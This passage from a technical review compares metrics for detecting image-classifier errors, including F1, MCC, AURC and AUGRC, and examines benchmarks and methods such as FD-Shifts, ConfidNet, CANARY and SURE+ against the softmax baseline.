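If errors are the positive class, F1 is 2 × 1,145 / (2 × 1,145 + 184 + 810), or 69.7%. If right answers are the positive class, the 7,861 accepted right answers replace the 1,145 caught errors in the formula, and F1 is 94.1%. The monitor makes the same 994 mistakes in both cases, but they lower F1 less in the second because 7,861 is much larger than 1,145.

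The F1 that a monitor can get without skill also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If correct predictions count as positives, a monitor that never raises an alarm would get an F1 of 89.2% on this classifier, only 5 points below ConfidNet. On a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, the same monitor would get 99.5%.

Readers can't always tell which definition a paper uses. Pinconschi and colleagues say the traditional choice is to count right predictions as positives, but they follow SelfChecker and count errors as positives, since the purpose is to catch them. The DeepInfer paper says that its metrics match SelfChecker's. But for one network trained on diabetes data, it gives 119 as the number of right predictions in one table and as the number of wrong predictions in another.

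### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Pinconschi and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as their main metric partly to avoid this confusion. It uses all four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{alarms} \times \text{non-alarms} \times \text{errors} \times \text{right answers}}}$$

The terms under the root are the row and column totals of a table like the one above. MCC is the ordinary correlation between whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether the classifier was wrong. It is 1 when the two always match, about 0 for random alarms and −1 when they never match. Swapping the positive class exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN, which leaves MCC unchanged, at 0.66 for the ConfidNet counts. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm makes the formula 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0.

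Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that accuracy and F1 can be misleadingly high on unbalanced data, while MCC is high only when a method does well on all four of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

But MCC still depends on the error rate. If $a = pt + (1-p)f$ is the share of inputs that raise an alarm, the formula becomes

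$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}$$

For the monitor with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 2%, MCC falls from 0.68 at an error rate of 20% to 0.36 at an error rate of 1%, nearly as large a proportional drop as F1's.

Even supporters of MCC accept that its values can mislead when the share of positives differs between datasets. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* compares two classifiers from separate publications. One gets 70% of each class right on balanced data and has an MCC of 0.4. The other is better, getting 80% of each class right, but its MCC is 0.3 because only 5% of its data is positive.

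*Mind your prevalence!* gives an example closer to what a monitor does. A model excludes half of its 2,000 cases as unsuitable. On the rest, it correctly classifies 71% of positives and 89% of negatives, up from 68% and 85% on the full set. MCC nevertheless drops from 0.520 to 0.377, because 90% of the remaining cases are positive, compared with 60% before. The paper proposes a balanced MCC, calculated as if both classes were equally common, which would rise from 0.54 to 0.61.

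Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, argues that no single metric can be perfect, because reducing a table of counts to one number always loses information. He also objects that extra errors can sometimes raise MCC, but this can happen only with more than two classes, so the objection doesn't apply to a two-by-two table of alarms and errors.

Macro recall is the metric that has all five of the properties Opitz examines. It is the share of each class that a method gets right, averaged over the classes. For a monitor, it equals $(t + 1 - f)/2$, which is 78% for ConfidNet and 50% for an alarm that is always on. Macro recall doesn't depend on the error rate or on which class is called positive. But this also means that it would be 79% in every row of the first table, including the row where three out of four alarms are false.

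Publishing $t$, $f$ and $p$ separately is more useful than publishing any of these summaries. Opitz points out that the recall for each class lets a developer estimate precision on data with a different class balance, provided nothing else changes. The developer could estimate F1 or MCC in the same way. Papers commonly report much less. Opitz examined 42 papers describing recent language-processing competitions and found that 23.8% gave a formula for their metric and 73.8% gave no real argument for choosing it.

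Wrong labels in the test set can distort all these figures, as *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows for measures including F1 and MCC. Suppose a classifier makes 100 real errors, and wrong labels cause 50 of its correct answers to be counted as errors too. A monitor that flags 60 of the real errors and one of the 50 mislabeled inputs has a real TPR of 60%, but a measured TPR of 61/150, or 41%. Bad labels can account for a larger share of the apparent errors when the classifier is more accurate.

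### Scores over all thresholds

Machine-learning papers avoid choosing a threshold by using scores that combine the results for all thresholds. One such score, failure AUROC, doesn't depend on how many errors the classifier makes, but it does depend on which errors they are. When a right answer and an error have equal scores, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) follows the usual rule and counts them as half a correctly ordered pair.

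The areas under precision-recall curves depend on the classifier's error rate. Random scores give an AUPR-Error equal to the error rate and an AUPR-Success equal to the accuracy, so an AUPR-Success of 92% is no better than chance for a classifier that is right 92% of the time.

Failure AUROC doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, so in the example with crude errors it would also be higher for the worse classifier. Two other scores depend on both accuracy and ranking. Both start by sorting the predictions from most to least confident.

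- AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among the accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. With $n$ predictions, it averages the error rates among the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to $n$.
- AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones, before averaging. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed it as a replacement for AURC.

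Lower is better for both. The difference is easiest to see with five predictions, one of them wrong:

| Confidence rank of the error | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0 | 0.457 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.257 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.06 |
| 5 (least confident) | 1 | 0.040 | 0.02 |

AUGRC falls by the same amount each time the error moves down one place in the ranking. AURC falls by 0.20 when the error moves from first to second place but by only 0.05 when it moves from fourth to fifth.

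For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC follows from the accuracy and the failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \times \text{acc} \times (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

The second term is the lowest AUGRC possible at that accuracy, and the first is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014. One with an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.93 has 0.0112 + 0.02 = 0.031. The second classifier ranks better but has more than twice the AUGRC. If a developer picked the coverage at random, on average about 1.4% of all inputs would be misclassified and accepted with the first classifier, and 3.1% with the second.

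AUGRC is also the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance that either both are wrong, or one is wrong and has higher confidence than the right one, but that chance is twice the AUGRC.

For monitors of the same classifier, accuracy is a constant in the formula, so AUGRC and failure AUROC always rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ only when a method also changes the classifier's predictions, as ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout do.

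### The dispute over AURC

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives far too much weight to errors with high confidence. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is the error rate with each error weighted by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The average weight is 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of about 0.7, while an error on the most confident of 10,000 predictions has a weight of about 9.8. Under AUGRC, an error on the most confident prediction counts only about twice as much as one in the middle.

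AURC can therefore differ greatly between systems with the same accuracy and AUROC. Suppose two systems each make ten predictions and get two wrong. In system A the errors are first and last in the confidence ranking, and in system B they are fifth and sixth. Both have an accuracy of 0.8, a failure AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of 0.10, but AURC is 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B.

Traub and colleagues found a real example on CIFAR-10. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, using entropy as the score, with DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier to reserve some of its probability for abstaining. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and failure AUROC, but dropout had better AURC. Much of the difference in AURC came from a few of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, the ones it made with the highest confidence. Traub and colleagues inspected these images and found that their labels were highly ambiguous or wrong. When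 a label is wrong, AURC may penalize a classifier most heavily for a confident prediction that is correct.

AURC has a reasonable defense. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), it estimates the error rate among accepted predictions for a target coverage chosen uniformly at random. That is a natural measure for a patient who has received an accepted diagnosis and doesn't care how many other cases the system rejected. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) use a version of AURC because it emphasizes confident errors, which in malware detection are the harmful apps that pass without review.

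Whether AURC breaks monotonicity, meaning that it can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse, also depends on how one measures ranking. Traub and colleagues use failure AUROC, which weights every wrongly ordered pair equally, and someone especially worried about confident errors needn't accept that weighting. The evidence about bad labels seems to be the stronger argument for AUGRC, at least on image datasets whose labels nobody has rechecked.

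Herzog and colleagues use excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. It is meant to measure only the quality of the ranking, but it still depends on accuracy. Random scores give an E-AURC of about 0.095 at an accuracy of 0.90 and 0.179 at 0.80. Subtracting the best possible AUGRC from the AUGRC has a similar problem, since random scores then give 0.045 and 0.08. Random scores give a failure AUROC of 0.5 at both accuracies.

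The choice of metric changes published rankings, though perhaps less than the main reported result suggests. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and report that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. For that result, they averaged each score's rank over 500 random resamplings of each test set. On the original test sets, the top three changed on only three of the six datasets, and first place, including any ties, stayed the same on all six.

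Changes were larger lower in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet rose from ninth to sixth. On BREEDS, which groups ImageNet photos into broader classes, dropout with entropy fell from fourth to ninth. But its AUGRC there was 0.0070, compared with 0.0063 for the best method, so a difference of five places can amount to less than one accepted error per 1,000 inputs.

### Computing the areas from a finite test set

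A few confident errors can change AURC a lot, so it can be unreliable on a small test set. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate is biased but approaches the true value as the test set grows. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, so the bound is about seven times smaller with 10,000 test examples than with 100. They also tested SELE, a simpler score that gives a lower limit for AURC. SELE was consistently too low, doubling it usually made it too high, and larger samples didn't reliably improve it.

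Details of the calculation can matter too:

- *Ties.* A score such as SelfChecker's share of matching layers takes few values, so many predictions tie. If a program happens to list right answers first within a tie, AURC will be too low. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the average over all orders of the tied predictions.
- *The summation rule.* *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) computes AUGRC by joining the points of the curve with straight lines. Adding up the values at the right-hand ends instead increases the result by $1/(2n^2)$ for each error, which can change the winner when two systems make different numbers of errors. The effect is large with the five predictions above and negligible with 10,000.
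- *Pooling.* *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides its data into five parts and tests a separately calibrated model on each. It warns that one AURC for all the predictions together can differ appreciably from the average of five, because equal scores from two models needn't mean the same thing.

The appendix by Traub and colleagues also has a small mistake in the weight of an error at rank $r$ in AUGRC. It gives the weight as $(N - r - 1)/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of predictions, which would be negative for the last-ranked error. By their own definition, the weight should be $(N - r + 1)/N^2$.

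### When a single threshold is the right test

A score over all thresholds suits researchers who want to compare methods in general. A deployed monitor uses one threshold, and which of two systems is better can depend on that threshold. System B, whose errors are ranked fifth and sixth, makes no errors if it accepts four of its ten predictions, while system A makes one. If they accept eight, B makes two errors and A still makes one. A clinic that could review 60% of its cases should therefore choose B, and one that could review only 20% should choose A. The two systems have the same AUROC and AUGRC, and B has the better AURC, so none of these scores shows that the better choice depends on how many cases the clinic can review.

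Traub and colleagues agree that a fixed threshold is appropriate for judging a specific application. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, for example, sets a maximum acceptable error rate for accepted predictions. An algorithm then uses labeled examples to choose a threshold that should keep the real error rate below this limit with high probability. The best confidence score is the one that lets the system accept the most predictions. Comparing scores this way is especially helpful when a classifier is often wrong. If it were wrong 70% of the time, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.34, which looks poor although the system could accept every correct answer and no errors.

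Herzog and colleagues start from the number of apps that analysts can examine each month, between 50 and 400. Each month, they use the scores from the previous six months, without labels, to reset the threshold so that about that many apps go to review. For most of the malware classifiers they tested, rejecting apps this way lowered the F1 on the accepted apps. The classifier with the highest overall F1 never had the best E-AURC.

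Reporting several operating points is a useful compromise. *ShiftGuard* reports the error rate at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, along with failure AUROC and AURC. Readers can look up the coverage closest to the one they plan to use.

None of these measures accounts for how serious an error is unless someone gives errors different weights. Without weights, a skin-cancer classifier's error counts the same whether it calls a melanoma harmless or a harmless mole a melanoma. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC and E-AURC although one makes much more serious mistakes, and that AURC can favor the system with the more serious mistakes. AUGRC can use weighted errors instead of counting all errors equally, but the formula based on accuracy and failure AUROC then no longer applies.

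A developer who can estimate the costs of missed errors and false alarms can use the alarm counts to decide whether a monitor is worth using. On 10,000 inputs with an error rate of 1%, a monitor with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 2% catches 60 errors and raises 198 false alarms. Assuming that checking a caught error costs little compared with missing it, the monitor is worth using if a missed error costs more than 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. At an error rate of 20%, the same monitor catches 1,200 errors and raises 160 false alarms, so it would be worth using even if a missed error cost only a seventh as much as a false alarm.

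## Whether special methods beat the softmax baseline across datasets, architectures and shifts

The 2021 comparison of four methods left out the MSP. A year later, Jaeger and colleagues made it the main baseline of FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests ConfidNet and several other special scores on six image collections and several kinds of distribution shift. They concluded that no special method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. Their tables support this, but the size of the softmax advantage depends on the softmax baseline and the classifier.

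### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Three of the six collections are the familiar SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The others are closer to real applications. iWildCam has photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, CAMELYON has microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumor, and BREEDS groups ImageNet photos into 13 broad classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested each classifier on familiar images first, and then on shifted ones:

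- *Corruptions* damage the image but not its label. The benchmark applies 15 kinds at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- *Sub-class shifts* bring in new varieties of known classes, such as a kind of ape that was missing from the training photos, or tissue from another hospital.
- *New-class shifts* bring in images for which the classifier has no correct label, such as a house number shown to a network that knows only apes and bears.

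Jaeger and colleagues compared 12 scores, using a small convolutional network for SVHN, VGG-13 for the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for the other three datasets. The scores included the MSP, entropy, the largest logit, five scores from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs, ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor that also trains the network to output a confidence. They then repeated part of the comparison with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, dropping ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and the DeVries and Taylor method and adding the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

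The table gives their AURC scores, in thousandths, for the convolutional networks. A lower score is better. "Dropout" is the highest softmax probability after averaging the 50 runs.

| Test images | MSP | Dropout | ConfidNet | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 6.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 87.6 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 10.1 |
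| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.7 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 94.0 |
| CAMELYON, sub-class shift | 143 | 151 | 132 | 143 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 175 | 173 | 176 | 188 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images added | 226 | 226 | 224 | 221 |
| CIFAR-100 network, Tiny ImageNet images added | 321 | 318 | 285 | 270 |
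| SVHN network, CIFAR-100 images added | 55.8 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

ConfidNet's AURC was lower than the MSP's in 10 of the 23 tests, higher in 12 and the same in one, counting ten tests that the table leaves out. Most of the differences are small. The two large ones are on CAMELYON, where ConfidNet's AURC was half the MSP's, and on iWildCam, where it was more than double. Short training is probably not the whole explanation for the iWildCam result. ConfidNet had only five passes over the training data there before fine-tuning, compared with 200 on CIFAR, but it had just three on CAMELYON.

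DeepGamblers and the DeVries and Taylor method did about as well as the MSP on CIFAR-10 but clearly worse on iWildCam, where their AURCs were 101 and 95.8. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that all three special methods fail to generalize beyond the kind of data their inventors tested them on.

The best softmax baseline was usually the dropout average, which needs 50 runs of the network for every image, rather than the plain MSP. On the six familiar test sets, the dropout average had a mean rank of 2.2 among the 12 scores, while the MSP had 6.2, slightly worse than ConfidNet's 6.0. Ranks exaggerate small differences (the MSP came ninth on CIFAR-10 although its AURC was only 0.4 thousandths above the best), but FD-Shifts still does not show that the score needing the least computation is the best.

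Dropout was also less safe with the vision transformer. Both versions were nearly perfect on familiar CAMELYON images. On the shifted ones, the dropout version's AURC was 304, compared with 62.5 for the plain MSP, mainly because its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the other network's was still 83.4%. Jaeger and colleagues had chosen the training settings on familiar images, where this problem did not show up.

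### Where the softmax scores lost

New classes were the main exception. The largest logit beat the MSP in most of these tests, and the Mahalanobis distance often did best with the vision transformer. Jaeger and colleagues write that on the "semantic" new-class shifts, where the new images resemble the old ones in context, the Mahalanobis distance came first only on SVHN, but it also came first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in their rankings. It came last on iWildCam, where the new classes were animals held out of training.

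It also did badly almost everywhere else. On BREEDS under sub-class shift, its AURC was 159, compared with 105 for the MSP. A monitor that uses it would do better on images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, but worse on unfamiliar images that the classifier might get right.

In the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues first remove the classifier's errors on familiar images, so the results don't show how well one score handles those errors and new classes together. The AURCs are high mostly because so many inputs have no right answer. When the CIFAR-100 network received SVHN images, only 20.6% of the test inputs had a correct prediction, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 468 thousandths, compared with 533 for the MSP.

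For the other shifts, the choice of score matters much less than the shift. On BREEDS, the MSP's failure AUROC fell from 93.8% on familiar images to 78.0% on new sub-classes, where all 12 scores were between 75.9% and 78.6%. Jaeger and colleagues also set thresholds for ConfidNet on familiar CIFAR-100 images so that at most 15% of accepted answers would be wrong. The limit held on familiar test images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

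### A rounding error in the baseline

Rounding may have made the MSP look worse than it is in some published comparisons. When the top logit exceeds all the others by about 17 or more, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the MSP to exactly 1. All such predictions then tie, so the monitor cannot rank them by certainty.

Rounding hardly affected the convolutional networks, but the vision transformer was so confident that rounding affected 82% of its predictions on CIFAR-10. Its failure AUROC was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, although the classifier and its logits were the same. That nine-point difference is larger than most of the gains reported for special methods. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers for their main results and recommend either doing the same or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax.

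### Each method on its own test

Dropout averaging and DeepGamblers change the classifier's predictions, and therefore which inputs count as errors, while a score such as ConfidNet's does not. Jaeger and colleagues object that failure AUROC is then computed on a different set of errors for each method, so a method can score well by changing the predictions in a way that makes its errors easier to detect.

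Suppose two classifiers label the same ten images, and each image gets the same confidence score from both. Classifier A is wrong only on the image with the fourth-highest confidence. Classifier B is wrong on that image and on the two with the lowest confidence.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.33 | 0.110 |
| B | 70% | 0.81 | 0.141 |

For A, only three of the nine right answers have higher confidence than the error, so AUROC is 3/9. B has seven right answers and three errors, which makes 21 pairs. The monitor correctly orders all 14 pairs that include a new error and three of the seven that include the old one, so AUROC is 17/21. B's AUROC is much higher only because B makes two more errors, both easy to find. AURC is worse for B because it depends on the number of errors as well as their ranking.

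The same thing happened to a lesser degree with real networks. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the highest failure AUROC of all 12 scores, 88.9%, compared with 87.5% for the dropout average. Corbière and colleagues had also reported ConfidNet as the better method, but this result supports them only on ranking. Averaging also raised accuracy to 75.5%, compared with 73.3% for ConfidNet's classifier, and by AURC the dropout average came second and ConfidNet sixth.

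AURC shows which complete system lets fewer errors through, but not which monitor to add to a classifier that a developer already has. For that choice, the FD-Shifts results favor ConfidNet more than the main table suggests. Jaeger and colleagues chose separately for each score whether to train the classifier with dropout. On CIFAR-100, they paired the MSP with a classifier that had 75.1% accuracy and ConfidNet with one that had 73.3%. In their analysis of rounding errors, they also give the MSP's AURC for a classifier with 73.26% accuracy, presumably the one they used for ConfidNet. It was 77.4, worse than ConfidNet's 72.7.

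With the classifiers matched in this way, ConfidNet beat the MSP on four of the six familiar test sets (SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CAMELYON), lost narrowly on BREEDS and lost badly on iWildCam. So ConfidNet often improves on the MSP for a given classifier, as Corbière and colleagues claimed. But the improvement is usually small, and a dropout average did better than ConfidNet on five of the six test sets.

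Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because it combines accuracy and ranking without requiring anyone to choose the weights. Three of them later joined Traub in arguing that the way AURC weights confident errors was a problem. Switching to AUGRC does not resolve the altered-classifier objection, since AUGRC also counts both accuracy and ranking.

### Ambiguous, corrupted and invalid images

In software engineering, Weiss and colleagues compared DISSECTOR, the softmax scores and several other monitors on difficult images. They made the ambiguous images with their own generator, AmbiGuess, and included some in the training data so that the ambiguous test images would be difficult but not unfamiliar.

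The table shows how well four monitors separated ambiguous and unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, as an AUC averaged over four network architectures with five training runs each. The "unfamiliar" columns average the adversarial, corrupted and invalid sets. The autoencoder is variational, the type that did best in SelfOracle's original test. MDSA measures the Mahalanobis distance between an image's activations and those of the training images in the predicted class.

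| Monitor | Digits, ambiguous | Digits, unfamiliar | Clothing, ambiguous | Clothing, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| DISSECTOR | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

DISSECTOR again scores close to the MSP, but the autoencoder is erratic. It detected clothing given to a digit classifier almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but its AUC for digits given to a clothing classifier was 0.49, no better than guessing. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild detailed images of clothing can also rebuild simple digits.

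Distances in feature space beat the softmax on images from foreign classes, both in these results and in FD-Shifts. The two seem to disagree on corrupted images. MDSA had an AUC of 0.87 on corrupted digits, compared with 0.78 for the MSP, but in FD-Shifts the MSP beat the Mahalanobis distance on corrupted images from both CIFAR sets.

Weiss and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if the image was corrupted, whereas Jaeger and colleagues counted it as correct if the classifier was wrong. The vision transformer in FD-Shifts labeled 93.2% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a perfect corruption detector would have raised more than nine in ten of its alarms on images the classifier got right. The FD-Shifts result is therefore the relevant one for predicting errors. The figures from Weiss and colleagues are more useful for finding out what kind of difficulty a monitor responds to.

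The MSP is also competitive on video. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* tested classifiers that recognize human actions from video combined with optical flow, which records the motion between frames. On Kinetics-600, the MSP had a failure AUROC of 87.3%, entropy had 86.9% and the largest logit had 81.3%. On EPIC-Kitchens, the MSP was slightly behind, but the best and worst scores differed by only 0.4 points.

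### Training methods that spoil the ranking

If the MSP is hard to beat with another score, a developer might try to improve the classifier that produces it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that methods for reducing overconfidence often make failure prediction worse, even though they seem an obvious choice.

They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without five such methods. The methods included label smoothing, which trains the network toward a probability somewhat below 1 for the labeled class, and mixup, which trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave the highest failure AUROC for all four networks. Label smoothing lowered it by 6 to 9 points, for example from 90.8% to 81.9% on ResNet110. Mixup lowered it to 86.9% on the same network, but reduced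 the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.14% to 2.97%.

This happens because these methods also lower the confidence of correct answers. If a network's average confidence is 0.8 on its errors and 0.99 on its correct answers, lowering the latter to 0.9 may bring confidence closer to accuracy overall, but it makes the two groups overlap more.

The damage was smaller on CIFAR-100, where ResNet110 lost about 2 points with label smoothing. Mixup even improved AURC on three of the four networks. On WideResNet, for example, AURC fell from 52.0 to 50.5 thousandths, although failure AUROC also fell slightly, from 87.8% to 87.5%. Judging from the published scores, accuracy rose from about 80% to 81%, which more than made up for the poorer ranking. So whether mixup harms failure prediction on CIFAR-100 depends on whether one evaluates the monitor alone or the whole system, which is the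 altered-classifier problem again.

Zhu and colleagues propose training for flat minima instead, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. They reason that if small changes to the weights rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one, right answers must have a comfortable margin. Combining two techniques for finding flat minima lowered the network's confidence in wrong answers, kept its confidence in right answers high, and beat the best earlier training method for failure prediction.

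The choice of architecture can matter even more. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues compared, a group of vision transformers gave the best uncertainty estimates. One of them reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a competing convolutional network, couldn't reach 99% no matter how few of its most confident answers were kept. A developer who can still choose the classifier could gain more from that choice than from most of the special scores in FD-Shifts.

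### CANARY

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* gives the most direct reply to FD-Shifts. Its method, CANARY, keeps the classifier frozen and keeps the MSP, but adds a second signal from the penultimate layer. The reasoning is that most feature distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the MSP already reflects. CANARY therefore discards the directions that separate the classes and looks at what remains:

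1. Collect the features of the training images that the classifier gets right, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from the new image's features. On ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, this leaves 256 dimensions.
3. Measure the distance from this remainder to its 100th-nearest neighbor among the training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the MSP and the distance into percentiles, $s_m$ and $s_r$, by comparing them with right answers in the validation set. Low values are unusual for a right answer.
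5. Combine the two, with a weight $w$ chosen on familiar validation images:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

Suppose one image has a percentile of 0.5 on both signals, and a second has 0.6 for the MSP but only 0.02 for the distance. With $w = 0.7$, the scores are −0.69 and −1.53, so CANARY ranks the second image as less reliable although its MSP is higher. With $w = 0.95$, the scores are −0.69 and −0.68, so the second image ranks slightly higher because of its MSP. The fitted weight was 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose MSP ranked predictions worst, and as high as 0.95 for networks whose MSP ranked them well.

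The main test used five ImageNet classifiers: ViT-B/16, ResNet-50, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4. Each was tested on 77 shifted test sets: 75 combinations of corruption and strength, a set of natural photos that are especially hard for networks to classify, and a set of artistic and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of the 385 cases on excess AURC and in 379 on failure AUROC, where its worst loss was 0.02 percentage points. It also beat 18 other scores on average, apart from a near-tie on ResNet-50. The table shows the averages for three of the networks, with AUROC in percent and AUGRC in thousandths.

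| Network | AUROC, Trust Score | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, CANARY | AUGRC, MSP → CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 82.62 | 85.37 | 85.45 | 98.2 → 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.57 | 85.31 | 85.76 | 96.1 → 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 80.73 | 83.18 | 84.06 | 155.3 → 153.3 |

The improvement is consistent but small. If a developer picked the coverage at random, CANARY would prevent an average of 0.2 to 2 accepted errors per 1,000 inputs. The 385 cases are also far from independent, because most use damaged versions of the same photographs.

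*A Canary in the Neural Mine* uses excess AURC as its main score and attributes this choice to the FD-Shifts protocol. But Jaeger and colleagues argued against excess AURC in that protocol, because subtracting the best possible AURC hides a method's effect on accuracy. The mistake does no harm here because CANARY never changes the classifier, so AURC and excess AURC differ only by a constant for each network.

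CANARY shows that a special score can beat the MSP on a fixed classifier under many shifts, which none of the methods in FD-Shifts did. But its main experiments don't include new-class shifts, where the MSP did worst in FD-Shifts, or anything like the medical and wildlife images in that benchmark. They also don't compare CANARY with ConfidNet. Outside the five main networks, CANARY was still better than the MSP on average but no longer came first. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, its failure AUROC was 79.59%, compared with 79.15% for the MSP and 80.07% for fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. CANARY also can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

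The extra storage and computing time are small. The stored features take about 0.6 gigabytes for ViT-B/16, and checking one image takes about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card. A developer can also use familiar validation data to predict whether the gain will be large enough to justify them, since it shrinks as the MSP's own ranking improves. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning, the one with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points and the other gained 0.08.

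### Two thresholds and SURE+

Li and colleagues try to cover the case that CANARY's main tests leave out, in which the inputs include both images the classifier gets wrong and images from new classes. They argue that one score can't detect both well. Their system accepts an answer only if an unfamiliarity score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds.

They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer (DeiT-B) on ImageNet, adding foreign images that were either similar ("near") or very different ("far"). With a single threshold, the MSP was still hard to beat. On CIFAR-100 with near images, its best F1 was 67.42%, and no other single score did better. Adding a second score raised F1 by at most 0.25 points with near images and 2.13 points with far ones. On ImageNet, the gains were at most 0.15 points with near images and 0.55 points with far ones.

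Even these gains are partly due to the evaluation method. Li and colleagues report the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds on the test data, and a pair can always match a single threshold if the second is set so low that everything passes it.

Their larger gains come from SURE+, a recipe for training the classifier. It alters the training images in two ways, searches for flat minima and keeps a running average of the network's weights. The table compares SURE+ with ordinary training, using only the MSP as the score. Each cell gives the result for near images, then far images, with F1 in percent and AURC in thousandths.

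| Classifier | Training | Accuracy | Best F1 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 77.32% | 67.42 / 57.03 | 202 / 368 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | SURE+ | 81.66% | 70.67 / 61.35 | 173 / 314 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16, ImageNet | Ordinary | 86.89% | 75.42 / 84.38 | 168 / 48 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16, ImageNet | SURE+ | 88.49% | 77.10 / 86.15 | 156 / 38 |

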